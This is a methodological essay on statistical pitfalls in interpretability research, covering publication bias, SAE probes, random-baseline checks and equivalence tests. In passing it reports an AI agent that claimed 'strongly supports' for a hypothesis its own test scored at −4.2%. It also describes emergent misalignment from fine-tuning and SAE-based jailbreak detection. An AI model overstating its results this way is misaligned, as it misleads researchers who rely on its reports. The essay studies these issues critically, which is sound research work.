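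The post gives no confidence intervals for the gap of 0.048. If half of the 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts were harmful, an AUC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.004, so the gap is far too large to come from the choice of prompts. However, the set contains only two new jailbreaks. For a claim about unfamiliar jailbreaks in general, the unit of analysis is the jailbreak, so the sample size is two, however many prompts use each one.

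The post also contains a real null result. The team tried several ways of adapting the SAEs to chat data, such as training them from scratch or resetting some of their features first, and found no significant differences between the methods. The researchers suggest that their setup may have been too noisy to reveal any. Without an estimate of how large a difference the experiment could have detected, the null result is uninformative.

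### Whether the task was a fair test

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that the experiment tested a claim about classification: that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe on a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the negative result is evidence about the limits of interpretability in general more than about SAEs. Marks thought it would be fairer to have a person inspect the features and discard the irrelevant ones, since this would make use of people's ability to understand them.

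Another reader pointed out that, given clean labelled examples of a concept, a linear probe is close to ideal for finding it. An SAE is trained without labels to find whatever concepts the model uses. If the model's concept of "harmful intent" differs slightly from the benchmark's, a probe that uses the model's concept could do worse. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

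Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied to Marks that the probing result was only one reason for the team's change of direction. He said SAEs had failed on several practical tasks, researchers had found many defects in them, and most of the successes seemed contrived or limited to exploration. He also argued that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap on that task counts against SAEs whether the model lacks the concept or the SAEs failed to find it.

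Smith and colleagues concede part of the objection in their post, writing that, in hindsight, they are unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs may also lack some of the relevant features, or represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because, like the 113-dataset study, it has no positive control. It is strong evidence against using these SAEs to detect harmful requests, but weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts.

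The team gave weight to other groups' negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, but not all of these results were independent of its own. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the 113-dataset study, which used the same layer of a closely related model and SAEs from the same collection. A flaw in that collection would have affected both studies.

### SAE research after the post

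The team continued to release SAEs. In December 2025 it published Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models that covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes transcoders, related tools that imitate part of a model's computation using sparse features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, present the release as a response to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind (2025) repeats that fundamental research on such tools is no longer a priority, but hopes researchers will use the collection to debug unexpected behaviour and audit AI agents.

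This is close to the March post's recommendation to keep using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour but stop expecting them to reveal a model's true concepts. Other groups have continued to improve the design, including Noroozi and colleagues with their shaped SAEs. The surge in SAEs' popularity is poor evidence that they are useful if researchers mostly hear about the successes.

### Indirect evidence of publication bias

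No one seems to have published a count of how often interpretability papers report positive results. The evidence for publication bias in the field is indirect, and most of it is weaker than it first appears.

Kantamneni and colleagues were surprised to know of only two earlier failures of SAEs on practical tasks. In one, SAE features were worse than single neurons at separating facts about geography, and in the other, SAEs were worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons. But they cited only three positive examples, plus two studies that favoured SAE probes. Two of these seven results were negative, so the record was not lopsided. It suggests that few researchers had tested SAEs on practical tasks, though it is unknown how many did so and did not publish their results.

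The DeepMind post is also ambiguous evidence of publication bias. Its results stayed out of the formal literature, but they were only loosely related, which may be why the team did not think they would make a good paper. A reader gave a clearer example in the comments. In a 2023 experiment, linear probes classified well but relied mostly on spurious correlations, and the directions they found were useless for steering a model. These results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the reader later thought they had deserved their own.

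*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes this as a general problem. Replications, critiques and small counter-results end up in blog posts, Twitter threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers rarely find them. Researchers also have little incentive to do such work, since it takes time and brings less prestige than a new method. Lan and colleagues know the field well, but their position paper, which calls for a shared platform, does not count how many results go missing.

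In a large academic publisher's survey of 11,069 researchers, 82% agreed that journals are less likely to accept null results. Among those who thought it important to share their null results but had not tried, 69% worried that journals would be unlikely to take them. Of the 2,119 who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results, 58% said that a journal had eventually accepted their latest one. The survey has no matching figure for positive results, so it cannot show whether journals treat null results worse, but it does suggest that many unpublished null results were never submitted. None of its figures are specific to interpretability, where many researchers publish through conferences, preprints and forums instead of journals.

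### Why the usual tests are hard to apply

In medicine and psychology, researchers often look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its standard error. Results should scatter evenly around the true effect, more widely for less precise studies. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, the plot is lopsided. Another method, the p-curve, plots the distribution of significant p-values. If there is no true effect, p-values are spread evenly, so about 20% of those below 0.05 are also below 0.01. If there is an effect and studies have 80% power to detect it, the share is about 74%. A flat curve suggests that a literature's significant findings are due to chance.

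Both methods need test statistics or standard errors, which interpretability papers often omit. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers usually summarise an intervention on a model with a single estimate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that such estimates are unstable when researchers search for circuits. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked 30 interpretability projects, 10 by people and 20 by AI agents. The most common consistency failure was missing statistical significance. This fits the general pattern, but it is weak evidence about published papers because AI agents produced most of the projects. A funnel plot also needs a common scale, and interpretability papers measure effects in many ways, from AUC to the share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces.

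One alternative is to count outcomes, which requires no p-values or standard errors. A researcher draws a random sample of papers, finds the first hypothesis each one tests, and records whether the data supported it. Two people code every paper independently so that readers can see how often the two coders agree. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study by Scheel and colleagues that compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports in this way. Results were positive in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

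A high share of positive results does not prove publication bias, because researchers may choose hypotheses that are likely to be true. The share is more informative when compared with that of another group. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods that route AI tasks to different components, rejects funnel plots as unsuitable for counts and instead compares papers at named venues with preprints. In interpretability, the natural comparison would be between conference papers and forum posts. If 90% of the papers and 70% of the posts reported positive results, about 60 of each would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. Forum authors also select what they post, so this comparison could understate the bias.

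In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) counted reports of positive and negative results in a neighbouring field, machine learning for solving the equations of fluid mechanics. In a random sample of articles, they found 232 whose abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 94.8% mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones.

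McGreivy and Hakim also examined articles that used a method known to be slower than standard techniques, whose authors had nothing to gain from comparing speeds. Only 8% of a sample of 60 such articles reported relative speed or cost in the abstract, compared with 80% of 76 articles that claimed to beat the standard techniques. This difference is evidence of selective reporting within articles and not just of a successful field. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that other factors could contribute, and they studied only one area of machine learning, so selective reporting may be more or less common in interpretability.

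In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers that make causal claims, such as that a certain circuit produces a behaviour. None had a section setting out the assumptions that its claim requires, and eight wholly or partly relied on a validation score in place of those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover different methods, and warn that the results do not estimate how common this problem is. The audit also does not measure publication bias, because it recorded what the papers disclosed, not whether their findings were positive.

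Lin and Liu also note that when researchers ablate a concept and see no effect, the model may have spread the concept across many components, so that the ablation missed most of it. In their larger audit, two people coded 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details, and agreed only 57% of the time on how fully the papers disclosed their assumptions. Anyone trying to count positive results consistently would need clear rules and probably the full texts.

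### How selective publication inflates effects

The effect of publication bias on reported results is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose that SAE features truly raise a probe's AUC by 0.01, and that many teams measure the gain independently, each with a standard error of 0.01. If gains vary across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.04, as in the earlier example of two probes, each team needs 16 datasets. A team publishes only if its gain is significantly above zero, which means at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.0196. Every published gain is then at least nearly twice the true one. The average is

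average published gain = 0.01 + 0.01 × φ(0.96) / (1 − Φ(0.96)) ≈ 0.025

where φ is the height of the normal curve, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.96 is the distance from the true gain to the cut-off in standard errors. Only 17% of the teams publish. Their papers agree with one another and none of them contains an error, yet together they exaggerate the gain two and a half times.

The same calculation gives the results for other true gains and sample sizes:

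| True gain | Datasets per team | Standard error | Share of teams that publish | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 0.01 | 17% | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 0.005 | 52% | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.0025 | 98% | 0.010 |

With 16 datasets per team, the published average is almost the same whether the true gain is 0.01 or zero, so readers who see only the papers cannot tell which is true. The two cases differ mainly in the number of unpublished failures per paper, which is about 5 if the true gain is 0.01 and 39 if it is zero. With 256 datasets per team and a true gain of 0.01, nearly every team finds a significant gain, and the published average is no longer exaggerated.

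In a field that seldom uses significance tests, researchers may instead decide whether to publish based on the direction of the result. If every team with a gain above zero publishes and the true gain is 0.01, the average published gain is only 0.013. If the true gain is zero, half of the teams still publish, and they report an average gain of 0.008.

### Other distortions, and how far openness limits them

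Publication bias can also draw too many people to a popular tool. Smith and colleagues suspect that interpretability researchers have over-invested in SAEs, and publishing every failed attempt would have given people more evidence when deciding what to work on. But weak baselines in some early comparisons also help explain the enthusiasm, and publishing every failure would not correct successes that were wrong. McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of the 76 articles claiming to beat standard techniques had used a weak baseline. When they repeated ten comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard technique won seven.

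Publication bias also leads to duplicated work. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, a paper on negative results in machine learning, that researchers waste expensive computing time on ideas that others have already tried without success. Duplication can be useful when the results are published. DeepMind, Kantamneni and colleagues, and the safety organisation Apollo Research all tested SAE probes at around the same time, and their published results gave the field several checks on the same idea. If each had kept its result private, the next team would have started from nothing.

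AI agents could make selective reporting worse by producing more research than people can check. Bai and colleagues describe an agent that tried to replicate a known circuit and wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its own test gave the circuit a score of −4.2%. Lee suggests that language models expect success because they learn from a literature that leaves out failures. Nobody had tested this when Lee proposed it, and the agent may have erred for another reason, such as remembering the original paper's conclusion.

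Interpretability arguably suffers less from publication bias than older sciences did. Experiments are often cheap to repeat, and researchers discuss much of their work on open forums, where they don't need a journal's approval to post. Moderators of the forum where DeepMind posted its results promoted the post partly because the results were negative. Shared benchmarks also help, since they can turn one team's failure into a standard test. The study in which SAEs did badly at removing bioweapons knowledge became part of SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, so developers can check whether a new design does better.

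These safeguards work best for famous methods. Karl and colleagues distinguish between showing that an established method falls short and reporting that a new idea did not work, and they think the first is easier to publish. The DeepMind post and the 113-dataset study both test an established method. Once a popular tool is in doubt, a negative result about it may even be easier to publish than a small positive one. A student whose new method fails does not have readers already interested in the result. Benchmarks are unlikely to record that failure, because developers choose which results to submit. Benchmarks are also less suited to claims about how a particular model works, since there may be no second method to compare. If publication bias is a serious problem in interpretability, it is probably worst for these less visible failures.

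## Trained sparse autoencoders compared with random ones

Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler tools. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested how much it matters that an SAE is trained. They fixed parts of an SAE at random values, trained the rest, and concluded that these baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, a match is a claim of equivalence, and the researchers did not set an equivalence margin. Their data support the claim only for causal editing, and even there the baseline was partly trained.

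### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues first trained four SAE designs on artificial activations built from known features, so that they could count how many of the features each SAE found. In the original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they wrote that SAEs recover only 9% of the true features, even though the reconstructions capture 71% of the variation in the activations. In the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, they limited the claim about recovery to three of the four designs, which recover 7–9%.

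The exception is TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active features for each input. It recovered 99.9% of the features in the easier of two settings and 43% in the harder one, so the task allows higher recovery than the other designs achieved. Their low figures show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features, which the mathematics of such dictionaries also predicts.

The artificial features were independent, unlike those in a real model. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, TopK scored 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many features it could use at once, and the other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the same benchmark and found scores from 0.56 to 0.79. These results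 are more favorable overall, but they are not directly comparable because Chanin's score starts from the SAE's features rather than the true ones.

### The partly random SAEs

Real models have no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to random baselines. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder stores one direction for each feature, and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. The researchers built three baselines:

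- **Frozen Decoder.** The feature directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen Encoder.** Random weights determine when each feature activates, and the decoder learns.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using four metrics. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. For the interpretability score, a language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and a second model uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how accurately a probe can detect a concept from one or five features.

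Causal editing tests whether changing features changes the model's answers in the intended way. For example, the researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model then places Paris in Japan. The score also depends on whether the edit leaves other facts unchanged, such as the language people speak in Paris.

An appendix gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds. A seed sets the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. These are the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

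| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

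No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does badly at causal editing, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which does worse at probing. Picking the best baseline for each metric makes a match more likely, because the highest score may be due to luck. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across the models and designs, although the paper's conclusion lists reconstruction among the metrics on which the baselines match them.

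The baselines with frozen decoders also keep a fully trained encoder, and some metrics depend only on the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE so that they belonged to the wrong features, its probing and interpretability scores did not change. Of the three baselines, only the Frozen Encoder randomises the part that these two metrics depend on. It scored 0.638 on one-feature probing, significantly below the trained SAE's 0.721. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's interpretability score averaged 0.90.

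The Soft-Frozen Decoder has more freedom than its name implies. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any of the SAE's 73,728 directions. This rules out close alignment, but not partial alignment. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to r, so each decoder direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature of its choice. If all 73,728 directions were purely random, the closest one would typically have a similarity of only 0.09.

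The researchers also tried tighter limits. When they required a similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a true feature, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. They take this as a sign that the score is robust. But the score is 0.562 when the decoder has the same kind of random start and doesn't move, so even a little learning in the decoder seems to matter.

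### What a match would require

The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is one-sided: training does not improve the score by more than some margin δ. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the trained SAEs are ahead by 0.03, as on interpretability and probing. With three seeds in each group and a standard deviation of s in both, the upper end of the 90% interval is

0.03 + 2.13 × s × √(2/3)

where 2.13 is the critical value of the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. This is below 0.05 only if s is less than about 0.0115. In the one-feature probing results, the standard deviation is 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the Frozen Decoder, or 0.021 when combined. The study would therefore fail the test.

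The 90% intervals below use the appendix values and allow the two groups to have different variances.

| Comparison | Trained minus baseline | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature (Frozen Decoder) | 0.029 | −0.011 to 0.069 |
| Probing, five features (Frozen Decoder) | 0.052 | 0.014 to 0.090 |
| Causal editing (Soft-Frozen Decoder) | −0.008 | −0.086 to 0.070 |

The exclusion bounds are thus about 0.07 for one-feature probing and causal editing, and 0.09 for five-feature probing, where the trained SAE is clearly better. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own tests of whether trained SAEs do better than each baseline, and found a significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The other 19 comparisons are not evidence that trained SAEs and baselines perform equally well, because a test with three seeds per group would detect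 a true advantage of 0.03 only about four times in ten if the standard deviation were 0.021.

Combining the results makes the trained SAEs' advantage in probing clearer. The researchers tested two SAE designs on three model layers. With either one or five features, the trained SAE beat the best baseline in all six settings. The average margin was 0.033 with one feature and 0.047 with five.

The unit of analysis for a claim about what training adds is the trained SAE, as it was the training run in Knopov and Shvai's example, so rescoring the same SAE does not enlarge the sample. When Chanin scored one SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times on causal editing, the standard deviation was 0.001, and for a second SAE it was 0.003. The trained SAEs in the table vary by 0.049 between seeds. The set-ups differ, but the contrast suggests that rescoring misses most of the variation.

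The choice of seed can even change which SAE variant scores best. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. On several metrics, including one-feature probing, a different variant scored best for each seed.

The interpretability comparison averages scores over 200 features from only one run of each SAE, so readers can't estimate variation between seeds from the paper. When Chanin repeatedly rescored an SAE, using a fresh sample of 200 features each time, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.010. If the same holds here, this scoring noise alone gives the gap of 0.03 a 90% interval of about 0.007 to 0.053. Variation between training runs would widen it further.

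A conclusive study would need more seeds but would be feasible. If trained SAEs are truly 0.03 better at one-feature probing, showing with 80% power that their advantage is below 0.05 takes about 15 seeds per group. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours per SAE, so training all 30 would take 15 days on a single GPU.

### How much training adds

It is more useful to compare a gap of 0.03 with the difference between the scores of a fully random SAE and a trained one than with the full scale from 0 to 1, on which it looks small. No SAE scores zero on these metrics. Random guessing already gives 0.5 on probing and interpretability, and a random SAE does better because some of its thousands of features match a concept by chance.

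Chanin provides these scores for an SAE on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and for a version with random weights that activates about as many features per input:

| Metric | Random SAE | Trained SAE | Added by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.096 |
| Probing, five features | 0.744 | 0.858 | 0.114 |
| Causal editing | 0.291 | 0.697 | 0.406 |

On this scale, the interpretability gap of 0.03 is nearly a third of what training adds, and the five-feature probing gap of 0.052 is nearly half. Korznikov and colleagues, however, describe the probing gap as a 6% shortfall and conclude that trained SAEs "do not substantially outperform" the baselines. These fractions are rough because the two studies used different SAEs and Chanin used fewer probing datasets.

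A researcher could define the margin δ as a fraction of the benefit that training adds. If the smallest loss that matters is a quarter of that benefit, δ is about 0.024 for interpretability, 0.028 for five-feature probing and 0.10 for causal editing. The observed gaps on the first two metrics exceed these margins, so more seeds would help to show equivalence only if the true gaps are smaller. On causal editing, the interval for the Soft-Frozen Decoder lies within the margin. Because this margin was chosen after the data were seen, the result does not establish equivalence, but it is reasonable evidence that an SAE can edit facts about as well when its directions stay fairly close to a random start.

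The same approach shows where a match between frozen and trained SAEs means little. On Llama-3-8B, one of the frozen SAEs failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.500 on probing. Yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The difference is only 0.042, so with enough seeds a failed SAE would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so causal editing could hardly distinguish good SAEs from bad ones there either.

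### Dead salmons and null controls

Random baselines have a longer history as a guard against false positives. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time ran many tests without correcting for their number, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

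In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. They replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones and passed 300 film reviews through it. Several patterns in the activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

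A random network, unlike the dead salmon in the fMRI study, carries information about its input. Different words produce different activations, and a probe can learn which ones go with good reviews. The probe's result is real, but it doesn't reflect anything the network learned. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained network's result stands out from the copy's. When they tested this on probes, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

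The idea of testing an interpretability method on a model with random weights goes back at least to 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. Some maps still looked plausible after they randomised the model's weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

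Heap and colleagues trained the SAE on a randomised model to test whether a score reflects what the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE, which tests whether the score reflects what the SAE learned.

All of these are null controls, cases with nothing to find that are included to show how often a method gives a positive result anyway. They guard against false positive claims. If a random SAE also scores highly, a high score is not enough to show that an SAE has found real features, even if the two scores differ. An equivalence test is used to support a negative claim, such as that training adds nothing worth having. To support that claim, the difference between the scores must be reliably small, and the metric must be capable of showing a large one.

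Korznikov and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion in the ICML version of the paper than in the version first posted. In the first abstract, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML abstract, they conclude that current metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This second conclusion requires only a null control, and the evidence supports it much better. However, two of the baselines include trained encoders, which complicates the conclusion because their high scores may reflect real learning.

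### Passing a null control is not enough

Méloux and colleagues call beating a randomised network "a very low bar", and an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) illustrates why. The paper examines the common practice of naming a feature after whatever it activates on most. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers of each of two small language models. They accepted a feature's label if the associated word was more than four times as frequent among the feature's activations as in the text overall. They tested this rule on 16 null features, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features, and it rejected all of them.

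They then removed 405 of the most strongly labelled features, one at a time, to see whether this hurt the model's prediction of the associated word more than its other predictions. It did for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but had different labels. The labels therefore contain real information, but more than half of the accepted features failed this second test.

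Those failures are themselves null results, and the researchers checked them with a positive control, removing directions they had constructed to affect a particular word. In the two configurations with the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the labelled features. In the other two configurations the positive control failed, so a negative result there is uninformative.

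Even the valid control may overstate the test's sensitivity, because a direction built to have a strong effect is easier to detect than an ordinary feature. A different intervention, which switched features on where they are normally inactive, gave positive results for 65% of them, so a feature that fails one test may still play a part in predicting its word.

### The metrics or the method

Defenders of SAEs can argue that random baselines score well because the metrics are poor, not because trained SAEs are. Chanin's audit offers some support for this. In tests with known features, probes using 16 SAE features detected single concepts with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs differed widely in how well they recovered the true features. On another metric, which Korznikov and colleagues did not use, a perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

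Other measures do separate trained SAEs from random ones. Heap and colleagues looked at how many different words activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, but in randomised models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAE features with concepts that people have labelled in images. Two versions of its matching score fell sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, but an existing similarity measure scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. An untrained SAE is easier to distinguish from a trained one than the partly trained baselines of Korznikov and colleagues are, so these results do not show that the better metrics would separate those baselines too.

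TopK recovered by far the most features in the artificial data, yet on Gemma-2-2B its frozen versions remained competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its success was an artefact of the simple artificial setting. Alternatively, TopK may have found many real features in Gemma that the metrics could not detect.

Defenders of SAEs who blame the metrics also weaken their own case, because much of the evidence in favour of SAEs comes from the same metrics. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, with several seeds where feasible, and reporting the gap on each metric. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) takes a similar approach in a small network that forecasts stock-market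 volatility. It compares the effect of each feature with that of randomly chosen ones and includes confidence intervals. Neither paper specifies how small a gap must be to count as a match.

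## Equivalence tests on probes: choosing the margin and counting the samples

Few interpretability papers state how small a difference must be to count as no difference, but two papers from 2026 do. One compares linear and nonlinear probes across ten models. The other examines whether an edit can remove a model's tendency to misbehave without harming its ability to portray bad characters. Both include enough detail to show how an equivalence test can go wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

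### Linear and nonlinear probes

Language models sometimes make confident mistakes, which a monitor based only on confidence will miss. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) tested whether a model's activations can help detect them. Carmichael trained a linear probe on a middle layer to predict when the model's error on a token would be larger than its confidence suggests. The probe's score is the rank correlation between its output and the error, controlling for confidence and the overall size of the activations. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation is 0.514 before these controls and 0.289 after. Most models scored between about 0.2 and 0.4, but five scored only about 0.1.

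A linear probe could score low because it is too simple to find the signal. Carmichael therefore trained small neural networks as probes, using the same training settings, and tested whether the two kinds of probe were equivalent. The two null hypotheses were μ ≤ −0.03 and μ ≥ 0.03, where μ is the nonlinear probe's score minus the linear probe's, averaged across models.

The unit of analysis is the model, so n is ten. Each model contributes one difference, averaged over several seeds. The mean difference was −0.012 (90% interval from −0.025 to 0.001), and the equivalence test gave p = 0.014, so the choice of probe changed the score by less than 0.03 on average.

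Ten models are enough for this margin only if the differences are fairly consistent. With 9 degrees of freedom, c is 1.83. If the mean difference were exactly zero, the test would pass only if

1.83 × s/√10 < 0.03

which means a standard deviation across models below about 0.052. For 80% power, the formula n = 8.56 × (σ/δ)² requires a standard deviation of at most 0.032, or about 0.030 after allowing for the difficulty of estimating it from ten models. The width of the reported interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.022, so the study was sensitive enough.

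The result is about the average, and individual models can differ by more. On GPT-2, the difference was −0.042, which is outside the margin.

The shared training settings are a more serious limitation, because a neural network may need different settings from a linear probe. In a separate comparison, Carmichael tried 12 settings for the nonlinear probe, picked the best on validation data and scored it on test data. On GPT-2, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.046. Across ten models, its average lead was 0.036, with a 90% interval of 0.024 to 0.047 calculated from the ten differences. This comparison may favour the nonlinear probe, since Carmichael does not report tuning the linear one. Still, the equivalence result applies only to the two training procedures tested, not to linear and nonlinear probes in general.

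Carmichael's broader conclusion does not depend on the equivalence test. Even the tuned nonlinear probe scored at most 0.172 on three of the models with a weak signal, but it scored higher on the models with a clear signal in the same comparison.

### Precise estimates from undertrained probes

Too little training data can also hide a signal. Carmichael trained linear probes on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose activations have 896 dimensions, using between 150 and 1,000 tokens per dimension. The score stayed between 0.145 and 0.153 up to 450 tokens per dimension, then rose to 0.215 at 600, 0.232 at 800 and 0.248 at 1,000.

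Carmichael treats a score of 0.15 or less as no reliable signal. A researcher who stopped at 450 tokens per dimension, or about 400,000 tokens in total, would probably have concluded that this model had none. Carmichael warns that "small confidence intervals do not guarantee adequate power". With 150 tokens per dimension, seven probes trained from different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.005, which gives a 90% interval of about ±0.004. An equivalence test would easily have shown that the score was within 0.03 of the 0.15 threshold, but with enough data the score was 0.1 above the threshold.

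The reason is that the seeds capture only one source of error. The score of a single probe can be written as

score = readable signal − shortfall from limited training + random variation

Averaging over more seeds reduces only the last term. The seven probes start from different weights but learn from the same small sample, so they all underperform by a similar amount and agree closely with one another. The interval therefore estimates the average performance of many such probes, which is lower than that of a well-trained probe, and adding seeds would only narrow the interval around that lower value.

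A researcher can rule out this kind of false null by adding training data until the score levels off. The score for the small Qwen model was still rising slightly at 1,000 tokens per dimension. A positive control on another model helps less, because models need different amounts of data. GPT-2 showed a clear signal with about 270,000 tokens, fewer than the Qwen model needed.

This matters for Pythia-410M, one of the models with a weak signal. Its activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the study's standard budget of 350 tokens per dimension is about 358,000 tokens, which would not have been enough for the Qwen model. Pythia-410M's score of 0.105 is the most precise in the paper, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.0009. Carmichael states that this model and others like it kept their low scores at budgets well above the threshold. If so, that is much better evidence of a weak signal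 than the small standard deviation.

### 195 test items from 75 prompts

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it misbehave on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) traced this in one model to a small set of activation directions that seem to represent what kind of person is speaking. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

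Nadaf also tried to repair models after fine-tuning by editing their weights. In one test, Nadaf checked whether an edit could remove the general tendency to misbehave while keeping the ability to play a bad character on request. If the two were separable, the edit should have reduced misbehaviour far more than it reduced this ability. It did not. Nadaf compared the difference with an equivalence band set in advance.

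The measurements came from 195 test items. Nadaf calls them probes, but each is a prompt with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and the score is how much more probable the model finds the misaligned answer. There were only 75 different prompts, and items that share a prompt are likely to give similar results. If m is the average number of items per prompt, here 2.6, and r is the correlation between items with the same prompt, the sample is worth roughly

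effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent items. When every item counts separately, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is 0.335 standard deviations. The table shows how this changes with r. The last column gives the power to show equivalence if the true difference is zero, using a margin of 0.4 standard deviations as an example and assuming that "reliably" means 80% power in an ordinary test.

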